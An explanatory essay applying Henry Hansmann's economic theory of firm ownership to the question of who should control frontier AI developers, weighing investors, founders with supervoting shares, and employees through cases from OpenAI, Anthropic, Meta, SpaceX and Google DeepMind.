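# Who Should Control Frontier AI Developers: Investors, Founders, Employees, Users, Nonprofits or Public Bodies

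## How a firm comes to be owned by one group

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known companies that do little else, while Google builds its Gemini models inside a much larger corporation. Like other companies, a frontier lab has a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the most important decisions. Control rights are the formal power to elect and remove directors and to approve or block major decisions such as a merger. Investors, founders, employees, users, nonprofits and public bodies all have some claim to these rights, and people disagree about whose claim is best.

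Several of these groups came into conflict at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME reported that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, under a structure Altman had helped design to keep market incentives from governing the technology. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, campaigned against the dismissal, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity. Altman was back within days. Three years later, Anthropic offered its shares to the public. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gives the company's name as Anthropic, PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests.

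Firms had to settle who controls them long before frontier labs existed, and Henry Hansmann, a professor at Yale Law School, has developed an influential economic account of how they do it. In *Ownership of the Firm* (1988), he pointed out that investors own most large American firms, but that there are many exceptions. Customers own wholesale cooperatives, electricity distributors and mutual insurers. Policyholders own nearly forty percent of American insurance companies, according to SciPod, a site that summarises academic research. Lawyers and accountants own the firms they work in, farmers own many of the companies that process and sell their crops, and nonprofits, which have no owners, are common in several service industries. Hansmann sought a single explanation for this whole pattern, which he gave at length in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) and more briefly in *Ownership and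 Organizational Form* (2006).

### Patrons and owners

Hansmann uses the word patron for anyone who deals with a firm as a supplier or a customer. A frontier lab has at least six groups of patrons. Investors supply money, chipmakers and cloud companies supply computing power, and employees supply labour, including scarce and expensive research skill. Business customers build the lab's models into their own products and operations, while consumers use its chatbots, many without paying. Data suppliers, such as publishers that license their archives, provide material to train the models. The groups overlap. Microsoft has been both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier of its computing power, and an employee with shares is also an investor.

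The list also leaves out outsiders, people who are affected by a lab but are not its patrons because they have no dealings with it. Examples include a novelist whose books the lab copied without a licence, a bookkeeper who loses a job to software, and a hospital patient whose records a criminal steals with a model's help.

An owner, in Hansmann's sense, has both the right to control the firm and the right to its residual earnings, which are what remains of its income once it has paid everyone with a contract. The two rights usually go together because people who control a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little incentive to make any. Control here means the formal right, even if the holder barely uses it. Small shareholders in a huge corporation may never influence a decision, but Hansmann still counts them as its owners because they elect the board and the profits are theirs. Many others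 can influence a firm without owning it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes this point about frontier AI, arguing that it has no single centre of control and that large investors and the companies that deploy the models have ways to influence it, as the labs do.

On this definition, investor ownership needs explaining as much as any other kind. A farm cooperative typically gives its members votes and earnings in proportion to the crops they deliver, while a business corporation does so in proportion to the money they put in. Hansmann describes the investor-owned firm as a kind of producer cooperative whose members supply capital. In theory, someone with no other dealings with a firm could own it, borrowing all the capital and buying everything else on the market. Such firms are rare, and the theory starts from the reason why.

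### The rule

Patrons who do not own a firm must rely on contracts, which protect them imperfectly. The firm may overcharge them, hide what it is selling, or change the terms once they can no longer leave. The resulting losses to patrons are the cost of contracting. Patrons who own the firm have no motive to exploit themselves, so giving ownership to someone who is not a patron would miss the chance to remove that motive.

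Were contracting the only cost, the answer would be simple: hand the firm to whichever patrons are most exposed, or share it among all of them. But owning a firm is costly as well. Owners have to supervise managers, reach decisions together and bear the risk of losses. So Hansmann adds the two kinds of cost together. The efficient owner is the group j for which this sum is smallest:

Cⱼ(ownership) + Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(contracting)

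Cⱼ(ownership) is what it costs group j to own the firm. Cᵢⱼ(contracting) is what group i loses in its dealings with the firm when group j owns it, and Σᵢ sums over all the groups of patrons. The second subscript is needed because one group's losses depend on which other group owns the firm. Employees, for example, may fare differently under investors than under customers. The most exposed group is therefore not necessarily the right owner, because its ownership might cost too much or might leave everyone else worse off by more than the group gains.

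Hansmann expects deliberate choice and competition among firms to produce roughly the result this rule describes, without any authority imposing it. He tests the rule on industries where one of the costs is large enough to see.

### What contracts cost

Market power is the simplest case. Economies of scale left America's many small farmers with few buyers, who could push prices down. The farmers responded by forming marketing cooperatives, which handle a large share of the country's basic crops, from wheat to oranges. Households in parts of the American West formed cooperatives to distribute electricity, which avoided both a monopolist's prices and the expense of having an agency regulate those prices. Hansmann also finds that users can give up ownership when a firm's market power weakens. Brokers and dealers used to own the stock exchanges where they traded, because trading gathers where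 there is already a lot of it, which gives an exchange power over its users. Once technology gave brokers and dealers other places to trade, major exchanges began converting to investor ownership.

Competition at the outset does not help patrons who become trapped afterwards, a problem economists call lock-in. Bank of America created the VISA credit card and licensed other banks to issue it, while it ran the clearing system and the advertising. Banks that joined had to invest in a system that Bank of America could change at will. Current and prospective members grew wary, their resistance began to limit VISA's growth, and Bank of America eventually sold VISA to the hundreds of banks that issued the card. The founders of its competitor MasterCard put the member banks in charge from the start. A software company that has rebuilt its product around one lab's model also risks lock-in, and how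 much depends on what it would cost to switch to another model.

In the early market for fertiliser and hybrid seed, farmers could not tell what was in the sack, and investor-owned producers took advantage of that. Farmers therefore set up supply cooperatives to make and sell the goods themselves. Investor-owned firms won the business back only once buyers could check quality, which they could do partly because federal rules required disclosure.

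Hansmann thinks the ordinary business corporation is the most conspicuous answer to hidden information. If a firm borrowed all its capital, it would need long loans, because with short ones it would always be in danger of a lender refusing to renew. Its owners could then gamble the money or pay it out to themselves, and leave the lenders to bear the losses when the firm went bankrupt. Regulators can prevent this at a life insurance company, because its assets are mostly financial and its future obligations are fairly easy to calculate, but they mostly cannot at a firm that puts its money into factories or research. The workable remedy is to make the suppliers of capital, or a large part of them, the owners. On this view, investors own firms because lending to a firm is dangerous, and the argument does not depend on investors having earned ownership or being the best managers.

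Finally, a long contract can create risk where there was none. Somebody who bought a whole life policy in the early nineteenth century paid premiums for decades in exchange for a fixed sum at death. The value of that sum depended on inflation and mortality over the whole period, which neither side could predict, so the two were in effect betting against each other. When policyholders owned the insurer, they got back as owners whatever they lost on the bet as customers. Frontier labs make large bets of this type with the companies that supply their computing power. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, a paper of October 2026, cites a news report that Anthropic's $518 billion build-out depends largely on deals that Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic would have to pay for those deals even if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

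The 1996 book lists more sources of contracting cost. Orts counts six in a review also titled *The Ownership of Enterprise*. The additions are conflicts among patrons who want different terms from the same firm, as older and younger workers often do, and alienation, the sense of detachment that makes some people prefer a cooperative relationship to an adversarial one.

### What ownership costs

Owners bear the risk that there will be nothing left over. Investors in a large public company can bear it easily because they can each hold a few shares in many firms. But tenants may be better placed than any investor to bear the risk of owning their apartment building. A retiree on a fixed pension, for example, loses if rents rise, and a share in the ownership of the building offsets that loss. Risk also seldom decides who owns a firm. Families own most of the farms that grow America's staple grains,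 although prices swing wildly, a farm may depend on a single crop, and competition keeps driving producers out. A corporation with thousands of shareholders could bear those risks far more easily, but Hansmann concludes that the incentive to work hard on one's own farm outweighs the risk.

Economists discuss the cost of supervising managers more than any other cost of ownership, but he plays it down. Some patrons make good supervisors. The owner of a franchised hardware store, for example, knows the trade, deals with the central office constantly and suffers when it performs badly. Employees should be good supervisors for the same reasons, particularly engineers and division heads, who see what management is doing every day. Yet employees rarely own large firms. In the United States and Britain, the owners are often scattered small shareholders, who are rather bad at supervision. If the quality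 of supervision decided who owned firms, we would expect a quite different pattern of ownership.

The difficulty of making decisions together seems to determine whether one group comes to own a firm. Hansmann's 1996 book gives the example of a four-storey cooperative apartment building with a broken lift. The residents of the lower two floors hardly use the lift. If they outnumber the people upstairs, they will vote for the cheapest repair rather than the quickest, even if the delay harms the upper floors far more than the savings benefit the building. Voting follows the typical member's preference and ignores how strongly anyone else feels. Reaching a decision also takes work, in meetings, persuasion and shifting alliances. As the owners' interests diverge, their decisions get worse and take more work to reach.

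Firms go to great lengths to avoid disagreement among their owners. Many agricultural cooperatives handle only one crop, even though handling several would be safer, because wheat growers and cranberry growers would want different things. Leading law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age, which left partners no financial reward for working harder but also nothing to quarrel about. Fast-food outlets are as locked in to their chain as the banks were to VISA, yet they seldom own it. A chain must be ready to expel an outlet that serves bad food, and Hansmann suspects that co-owners, who expect equal treatment, cannot bring themselves to expel one another.

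### Similar interests and weak owners

Two or three people with different interests can share a firm because they can negotiate, as when one partner puts up the money and another runs the business. Hansmann finds that when there are more owners, they nearly always come from a single class of patrons and have, or arrange to have, nearly identical stakes. Investors can do this better than any other group, because every share of common stock is the same and shareholders who disagree about other things can agree that they want their shares to be worth more. Hansmann considers this an important reason that investor ownership dominates. Employees can also do it where they do much the same work, which is why lawyers own law firms while the welders, accountants and designers at a car manufacturer generally do not own the company.

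He acknowledged that the pattern might not last. Stock options already give managers part of the profits, and loan agreements can give lenders tighter control over management than shareholders have. He wrote in 2006 that as contracts grow more sophisticated, different kinds of groups may come to share control of one firm. Several frontier labs have since tried some form of sharing control.

Hansmann also finds that a group may be worth having as owners even if it can barely control the firm. The policyholders of early life insurers were scattered and had little power over managers, whom a few investors could have watched closely. Policyholder ownership was still better, because it meant nobody else had the right to strip the reserves for profit, and that protection mattered more than good supervision. On Hansmann's reading of the evidence, the most important thing is that vulnerable patrons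 do not face a firm that belongs to somebody else. This weakens a common objection to users or employees owning a frontier lab, that they could never supervise its management, because they might not have to. It does not answer the objection that they would disagree among themselves.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a frontier lab could be controlled by its investors, its employees, its users or a nonprofit, which is an organisation that has no owners and may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. The figures below are invented and only show how the calculation works. Nobody has measured these costs for a real lab.

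| Who controls the lab | Cost of ownership | Cost of contracting, all patrons | Total | Harm to outsiders | Total with harm | Total if regulation halves the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Employees | 6 | 11 | 17 | 8 | 25 | 21 |
| Users | 15 | 9 | 24 | 5 | 29 | 26.5 |
| Nonprofit | 7 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 17 |

Investors get a low cost of ownership because they spread their risk and want the same thing. Users get a very high one because there are millions of them with little in common. The nonprofit has no owners, so its cost of 7 represents slack among managers whom no owner supervises. If only the costs to patrons are counted, investor ownership has by far the lowest total, at 8 compared with 16 for the nonprofit.

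Adding harm to outsiders reverses the order. The total for investors rises to 20, because in this example they gain from sales that harm other people, while the nonprofit's rises only to 18 and is now the lower of the two. If regulation halves the harm under every controller, the totals fall to 14 for investors and 17 for the nonprofit, so investors have the lower total again. With these figures, removing just over a fifth of the harm would be enough to put investors back ahead.

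The nonprofit's lead also depends on the 2 in the harm column, which assumes that a lab under nonprofit control would do one-sixth of the harm that an investor-owned lab does. If that figure were 4, the nonprofit would tie with investors at 20, and if it were any higher, the nonprofit would lose even without regulation. An opponent of investor control therefore has to show that a different controller would make the lab behave differently. The example also makes regulation look better than it should, because it leaves out the cost of running the regulator and of complying with its rules.

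### People who have no contract with the firm

The harm column extends Hansmann's theory. His formula minimises costs for patrons only, so an owner that suited every patron would count as efficient even if it poisoned the neighbours. The omission matters little for most of his cases, such as hardware cooperatives, which do little harm to outsiders, but it matters a good deal for AI. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, treats the structure of AI labs as a policy issue because the technology has large effects, both good and bad, on people outside the firm. The column should show harm minus benefit, because a controller so cautious that it delayed a useful medicine would also leave outsiders worse off.

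Sacchetti and Borzaga (2021), in *The foundations of the "public organisation"*, make a similar extension but propose a different remedy. They would give another group a share in controlling a firm whenever including it reduces the costs to excluded people by more than it adds to the cost of deciding together, rather than look for the single best owner. They imagine an investor-owned hospital that closes its local diabetes clinics to save money. Patients who cannot travel get worse, and relatives take on the care unpaid. Managers who answered to patients as well as investors would have grounds to refuse the closures.

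The proposal works best where the excluded people are easy to find, as a hospital's patients are. The outsiders of a frontier lab may include most of the world's population and people not yet born. They could not meet, and would not agree if they did, so the difficulty of making decisions as a group, which Hansmann thinks decisive, would be greatest for them. In practice a trustee, a government or someone else has to act on their behalf, and the problem of supervision returns because outsiders cannot check on their representative.

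### Why survival is not proof

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from which forms of ownership survive. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) had earlier argued that, unless government dictates otherwise, the form that survives in an activity is the one that delivers what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. Hansmann infers efficiency from survival only where ownership can change hands easily and where law, tax and regulation do not strongly favour one form. He thinks the United States meets these conditions reasonably well. He exempts nonprofits, because they can last indefinitely without earning any return on their capital and their managers gain nothing by selling them. He also concedes that there is relatively little rigorous evidence on the size of the costs he describes.

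Willoughby and Fignole (2025), in *What do capitalists do?*, accept Hansmann's classification of firms but think he overstates the role of efficiency. According to SciPod's summary, they argue that founders mostly pick from the standard legal forms on offer, so old habits and laws keep a form common whether or not it is the most efficient. Firms can also adapt without changing owners, as when an investor-owned company raises wages to keep its staff. In Hansmann's account, the potential victims of exploitation seek ownership to protect themselves. Willoughby and Fignole's most damaging objection is that the people who stand to profit from exploitation want ownership just as much, and may have more money to buy it.

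Hansmann himself gives limited liability as an example of a rule that may have survived for bad reasons. Under this rule, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even when the company has injured someone who never dealt with it. He considers it arguable that the rule is inefficient for such injuries, and that it persists because people who might be injured one day cannot organise to change it. A frontier lab's outsiders are in the same position. Customers and lenders can punish a firm that treats them badly by going to a competitor or demanding better terms, but outsiders have no business to withdraw.

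The prevalence of investor ownership is fair evidence that it keeps costs low for patrons, but very little evidence that investors should control a technology with large effects on everyone else. Frontier labs are also few and young (OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021), so market selection has had hardly any time to weed out their mistakes.

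## The case for investors, and for founders with extra votes

By Hansmann's tests, investor ownership suits a frontier lab better than it suits most companies. A lab spends its investors' money on electricity, salaries and experiments, and if the resulting model disappoints, there is little left for a lender to seize. At SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI lab xAI in February 2026, the AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A lab can borrow against its chips and data centres, but few people would lend for decades against a research programme without some power over whoever runs it.

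Investors can also spread the risk of failure over many companies, whereas a researcher may have salary, savings and reputation tied up in one lab. An investor who loses faith in a lab can sell their shares to another investor without taking money out of the lab. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it first sold shares to the public in June 2026, and that its market value passed $2 trillion before enthusiasm faded. Shareholders who sold as the price fell were paid by other investors, and SpaceX kept what it had raised.

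The most practical argument is the amount of money involved. In October 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) described a $6.5 billion funding round at OpenAI as one of the largest in history. In February 2026, OpenAI announced commitments of $110 billion, about seventeen times as much, and Anthropic announced a $30 billion round. Even SpaceX's record sale was expected to leave less than $18 billion for AI. Fortune (2026) calculated shortly before the sale that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds were already committed to debts and a purchase of radio spectrum.

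Charity could not replace this money. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Americans had given a record $617 billion to all charities, only a fifth more than the cost of Anthropic's planned build-out, although Anthropic would spread that cost over several years. Of the other groups that might claim control, only governments could raise this much. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected for-profit labs to outbid nonprofits for both capital and engineers, because a nonprofit cannot sell shares or give them to its staff.

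### Money without votes

A lab that needs this much capital has to promise investors most of its profits, but it may not have to let them choose its board. Investors have lately paid record sums for shares that give them little or no say. The public shareholders of SpaceX cannot outvote Musk. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. Companies that list with more than one class of stock usually do so to let insiders keep most of the votes. They made up 41 percent of all American listings in 2025, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida.

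A defender of investor control can answer that these shareholders rely on substitutes for a vote. Securities law forces a listed company to disclose its finances, the founder usually has a fortune in the same shares, and anyone who dislikes the result can sell. Investors may also accept weak terms only while they fear missing a boom. Still, the evidence so far is that a lab can raise enormous amounts without giving investors control, so the case for investor control has to rest on how well investors would use it.

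### Investors who are also suppliers

Hansmann's strongest argument for investor control was that investors agree with one another, since every share is worth more when the company does well. This holds for pension funds and index funds, but less well for frontier labs, whose largest investors are often also their suppliers. Amazon committed $50 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026.

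Suppose a cloud company owns 10 percent of a lab and finds a way to raise the lab's annual bill by $1 billion. The cloud company collects the whole $1 billion and loses only $100 million as a shareholder. The other shareholders bear the remaining $900 million, so they need protection from this investor. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* finds that large technology companies typically invest in AI startups for strategic reasons, such as early access to technology and talent or new markets for their own products. A backer with those aims might push for a faster release than an ordinary shareholder would want, or might prefer that the lab never become a serious competitor.

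The same company may also back several rivals. In August 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed a stake in SpaceX worth nearly $94 billion, and Nvidia disclosed one worth nearly $21 billion, according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Jumps After Multibillion-Dollar Stakes Revealed* (2026). Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and part of Anthropic, so it has money in three competing labs. Withholding votes from such investors, as Anthropic does, removes one conflict of interest, though a lab still has trouble refusing a company that supplies its computers.

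### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

The more serious difficulty is the harm column in the worked example above. Shareholders of a company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. If a model helped someone start an epidemic on that scale, the company could not compensate the victims for most of their losses. Shareholders' possible gains are not capped as their losses are, so they have reason to favour gambles that look bad once everyone's losses are counted.

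American law gives directors some room to be careful. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe a norm, strongest in Delaware, that shareholders' financial returns should prevail when safety and profit conflict. But courts rarely second-guess directors who can plausibly connect a decision to the company's long-term value, so Weiss thinks people overstate the danger that shareholders will sue a board for being careful. A director who delays a risky model can cite the risk of lawsuits, lost customers and angry regulators. However, this legal freedom is not much use to directors if shareholders can vote them out for using it, so a good deal depends on what shareholders want.

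### Shareholders with ethical preferences

In 1970 the economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money within the rules and leave good works to their shareholders. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales agree that a company should serve its shareholders, but they think this involves more than making money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they note that people who own shares also pay extra for fair-trade coffee and electric cars, so shareholders are unlikely to want their companies to consider only money.

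Friedman's division of labour works for ordinary charity, because a shareholder can donate a dividend as well as a company can donate its profits. It fails when a company can avoid a harm far more easily than its shareholders can repair it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines for guns. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to spend the profits on campaigns for gun control. A lab whose model could help someone make a biological weapon is an even clearer case, because shareholders could not use their dividends to undo the result. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on broad questions of company policy and that managers follow the results.

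A later model, which the two built with Eleonora Broccardo in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), explains why such votes might work even if people are fairly selfish. Suppose a precaution would cost a lab Π in profit and spare outsiders harm worth H. A shareholder owns a fraction s of the lab and cares about other people's losses λ times as much as her own. If her vote decides the matter, she will choose the precaution when

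λ[H − (1 − s)Π] > sΠ

The right-hand side is her own share of the lost profit. The left-hand side is the harm avoided minus what the other shareholders give up, with the difference scaled down by her limited concern for others.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could spend $10 billion on the precaution and prevent $30 billion of harm. A saver with $10,000 in the lab would lose $100, and she would vote for the precaution if she valued a stranger's loss of a million dollars at more than half a cent of her own money. A founder who owned 40 percent would lose $4 billion, and he would vote for it only if he valued the same loss at about $170,000 or more of his own money. Scattered shareholders can be generous because each gives up so little, which is a real argument for giving them more power than a founder with a large stake.

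The argument weakens when H is a small chance of a catastrophe, because shareholders would first have to agree on the chance. One who puts it at one in a hundred and one who puts it at one in a billion will vote differently even if they care equally about other people. The evidence that might settle the disagreement is mostly inside the lab, and an individual saver has little reason to study it because her vote will almost never decide the outcome. Hart and Zingales also identify a problem they call amoral drift, in which a bidder who cares only about profit can offer a premium for the shares, and small shareholders may sell because none of them feels responsible for the outcome. Getting a vote also requires buying shares, so people who own none still depend on the goodwill of people who do.

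Shareholder votes at Meta, which owns Facebook and develops frontier models, give a rough idea of how far such goodwill extends. In 2025 some investors proposed that the company address antisemitism and hate on its platforms. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), a memo supporting a similar proposal the following year, calculates that more than 46 percent of the votes cast by independent shareholders, excluding the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, were in favour. That was among the highest levels of support for any human rights proposal at an American company that season, but the proposal would have fallen short of a majority even without Zuckerberg's votes.

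### Shareholders who own a little of everything

Even shareholders who care only about their returns may object when a lab harms outsiders, if they also own shares in the companies harmed. Madison Condon, a law professor, made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A fund that holds shares across the whole economy owns part of the oil companies, but also part of the insurers, farms and ports that a warmer climate damages. It may therefore gain overall when an oil company cuts its emissions, even if that company's profits fall. Likewise, a fund that owns part of a lab and part of every large bank loses money when criminals use the lab's model to rob the banks.

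But a diversified shareholder has a financial reason to prevent harm only when it lowers the value of the portfolio. If software replaces bookkeepers, their former employers may become more profitable, and a fund that owns shares in those companies gains from the bookkeepers' loss. Deaths reduce the portfolio's value only through lost customers and workers. Competition between labs also makes it harder for shareholders to reduce danger. A fund that persuades one lab to hold back may just shift the business and the danger to another, and a fund that pressed all the labs to slow down together could face a challenge under competition law.

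The value of a diversified portfolio is a particularly poor guide to the worst risks. Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, and releasing a certain model would add $1 trillion but carry a 0.5 percent chance of killing everybody. The expected loss to the portfolio is $0.5 trillion, so a fund that counted only money would approve the release. The expected number of deaths, out of eight billion people, would be 40 million. These figures are invented, but the problem does not depend on them, because the most a portfolio can lose is its whole value, which is tiny compared with what humanity would lose. Shareholders would die too, and might refuse the gamble for that reason, but then their fear of death would protect outsiders and their diversification would contribute nothing.

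At several labs the preferences of diversified shareholders hardly matter anyway, because a founder has most of the votes.

### Protecting a founder's vision

The best-known defence of founder control is *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani. They think many founders want control so that they can carry out a plan, rather than to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense, as critics usually assume. A founder may expect the plan to earn unusually high returns when investors cannot evaluate it or do not believe in it. Henry Ford fell out with the backers of his early car companies before he built the one that succeeded. If investors can remove a founder whenever they lose patience, they may stop the plan before anyone finds out whether it works. If the plan succeeds, all shareholders profit in proportion to their shares, so investors can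 sensibly agree in advance to leave the founder in control. In return, the law should protect them against a controller who takes more than a fair share.

The theory seems to suit frontier AI, where a lab may spend for years on research that looks wasteful to outsiders. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, add an argument from the history of corporate law. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means set out the classic worry that scattered shareholders in a large company would leave a hired manager with no stake in it free to run it for himself. Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that a founder with most of the votes solves this problem, because someone with power is watching the managers. They cite Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet, who used extra votes to back bets that took a decade to pay off.

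Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites and which go back to 1980, give the argument some support. Technology companies with several classes of shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms, including extra votes. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder grows old or loses touch.

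Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel focus on that later period in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder who is the best person to run a company at thirty may not be the best at sixty, but he will still have the extra votes. Their example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom into his nineties, while people close to him fought in court over whether he was still mentally competent. A founder can also sell most of his shares without losing control. If each of his shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, he keeps a majority of the votes as long as he owns more than one-eleventh of the company (about 9 percent). Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to renew them.

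A more basic limitation for outsiders is that Goshen and Hamdani's theory justifies founder control by the profits that investors eventually share. A founder who gave up profit to make a model safer would be spending investors' money on other people, which may be admirable but is not something the theory justifies. Founder control allows that choice, which investor control might prevent, but it also allows a founder to take risks that investors would refuse. The outcome depends on the founder's character and beliefs, and outsiders cannot replace a founder who turns out badly or changes his mind.

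### Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg owns nearly all of Meta's Class B shares, which have ten votes each. They give him 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the equity, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. His share of the vote is larger at actual meetings because some small shareholders do not vote. Based on the share counts Meta (2026) published for its May 2026 meeting, Class B made up about 66 percent of the votes present, enough to outvote all the other shares combined.

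According to one investor's supporting statement in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a 2025 proposal to move to one vote per share had 88 percent support from outside shareholders. It failed, and Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reports that outside investors' proposals in 2026 failed too, including one for an annual report on the risks of the data Meta uses to train its AI. Meta's board defends the share structure by arguing that it lets management focus on the long term.

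Meta's spending on AI is a good test of that defence. According to the same investor's statement, Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025, when the scale of that spending alarmed shareholders. At a company that investors controlled, the chief executive could have lost his job or his budget after such a fall. Goshen and Hamdani would see a founder protecting a plan that the market does not yet understand, while Bebchuk and Kastiel would see a founder nobody can correct. The fall in the share price does not show which view is right.

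Zuckerberg has also changed his position on releasing AI models openly, which has consequences for safety. In July 2024 he published a letter in favour of letting anyone download and modify them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Many safety researchers would prefer the later position, but outsiders would have had just as little say if he had made Meta's policy less safe.

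At SpaceX the founder's control is more complete. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes after the public sale at about 82.4 percent. His Class B shares, which also carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the board as a separate class, and his combined votes are enough to elect the remaining directors. He reported owning 48.4 percent of the company as of June 30. According to Webull, a brokerage site, this figure includes about 1.3 billion shares that he will keep only if SpaceX meets demanding targets, and 350 million that he has only an option to buy. Without these shares, his stake is about 41 percent. He can already vote the 1.3 billion unearned shares.

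Overseers of several investment funds objected in a letter before the sale. Their main complaint, as summarised by Fortune (2026), was that only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he can lose these posts only if he votes against himself. Shareholders would not get much help from the courts either, because the company's bylaws send most lawsuits to a new Texas business court or to compulsory arbitration. The corporate law scholar Ann Lipton told TechCrunch, in *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*, that in most cases there would be no lawsuit at all. These limits remove much of the protection against self-dealing that Goshen and Hamdani wanted investors to have in exchange for their patience.

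Musk once favoured a weaker arrangement. In early 2024 he wanted about a quarter of the votes at Tesla before he would develop AI there. In a post quoted in *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), he described this as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". He was bargaining with Tesla's shareholders at the time, so he may never have held this as a principle. Within two and a half years, his AI lab had given up its status as a public benefit corporation and he had put it into a company where nobody can overturn him.

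Founders of newer labs have obtained similar powers long before selling shares to the public. The Information reported in 2025 that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, can outvote all the other directors combined on the board of her company, Thinking Machines Lab. Investors still put about $2 billion into the company that year.

### DeepMind inside Google

The founders of DeepMind, a London research company, had no such votes. They sold it to Google in 2014, when few other buyers could pay for their research. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, recounts that Hassabis, one of the founders, made the sale conditional on limits to military use. Google then covered DeepMind's losses for years. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 record a loss of £477 million, and its parent wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year.

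For several years DeepMind's founders tried to win back some independence. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, and one of their ideas was a legal structure of the type nonprofits use. According to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes The Wall Street Journal, Hassabis told his staff on a video call in April 2021 that the negotiations were over. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

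Google's refusal is unsurprising under Hansmann's theory. Google had supplied the capital, and giving up control would have left it exposed to whatever DeepMind's new directors did with the results. DeepMind's founders had sold their shares, so they could ask for independence but could not vote for it. Alphabet's ordinary shareholders did not decide the matter either, because Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra votes.

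Google then integrated the lab more closely into the company. It merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023, and in August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind's chief executive, which Google described as a move to a larger role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that power was shifting to Google's California headquarters and that the lab was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive and does not have a chief executive title (*The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, Fortune, 2026).

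The limits on military use did not last. In February 2025, Google dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons. It later agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. An independent DeepMind might have signed a similar contract, since it would have needed money. But the decision was Google's. Alex Turner, a researcher there, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned when he failed.

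## The case for employees

The DeepMind researcher who resigned over Google's military agreement had no vote on it, and neither did his colleagues. The first argument for giving employees more control is that they know what happens inside the lab. They run the tests that show whether a new model can do something dangerous, and they notice when managers cut those tests short to meet a deadline. Outside directors mostly know what executives choose to tell them. For this reason, Hansmann expected employees to supervise managers well. Their advantage should be larger at a lab, where few outsiders could tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one.

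Employees also have a lot to lose. An engineer who has spent years on one lab's internal software has skills that are worth less elsewhere. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually, often over four years, and forfeit any they have not yet earned if they leave. Someone who joined a lab because it refused military work cannot easily leave if it later accepts such work.

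Employees could have varying degrees of power over a lab. If they owned it, they would elect the board and keep the profits, as the partners of a law firm do. If they had only some of the board seats, as German law requires at many companies, they would have a say while shareholders kept the majority. A protected right to object or report would give them no control, but it would let them refuse certain work or take a concern to a regulator without losing their jobs. Employees' knowledge is a reason to give them any of these powers, but ownership would also require them to pay for the lab and agree on how to run it.

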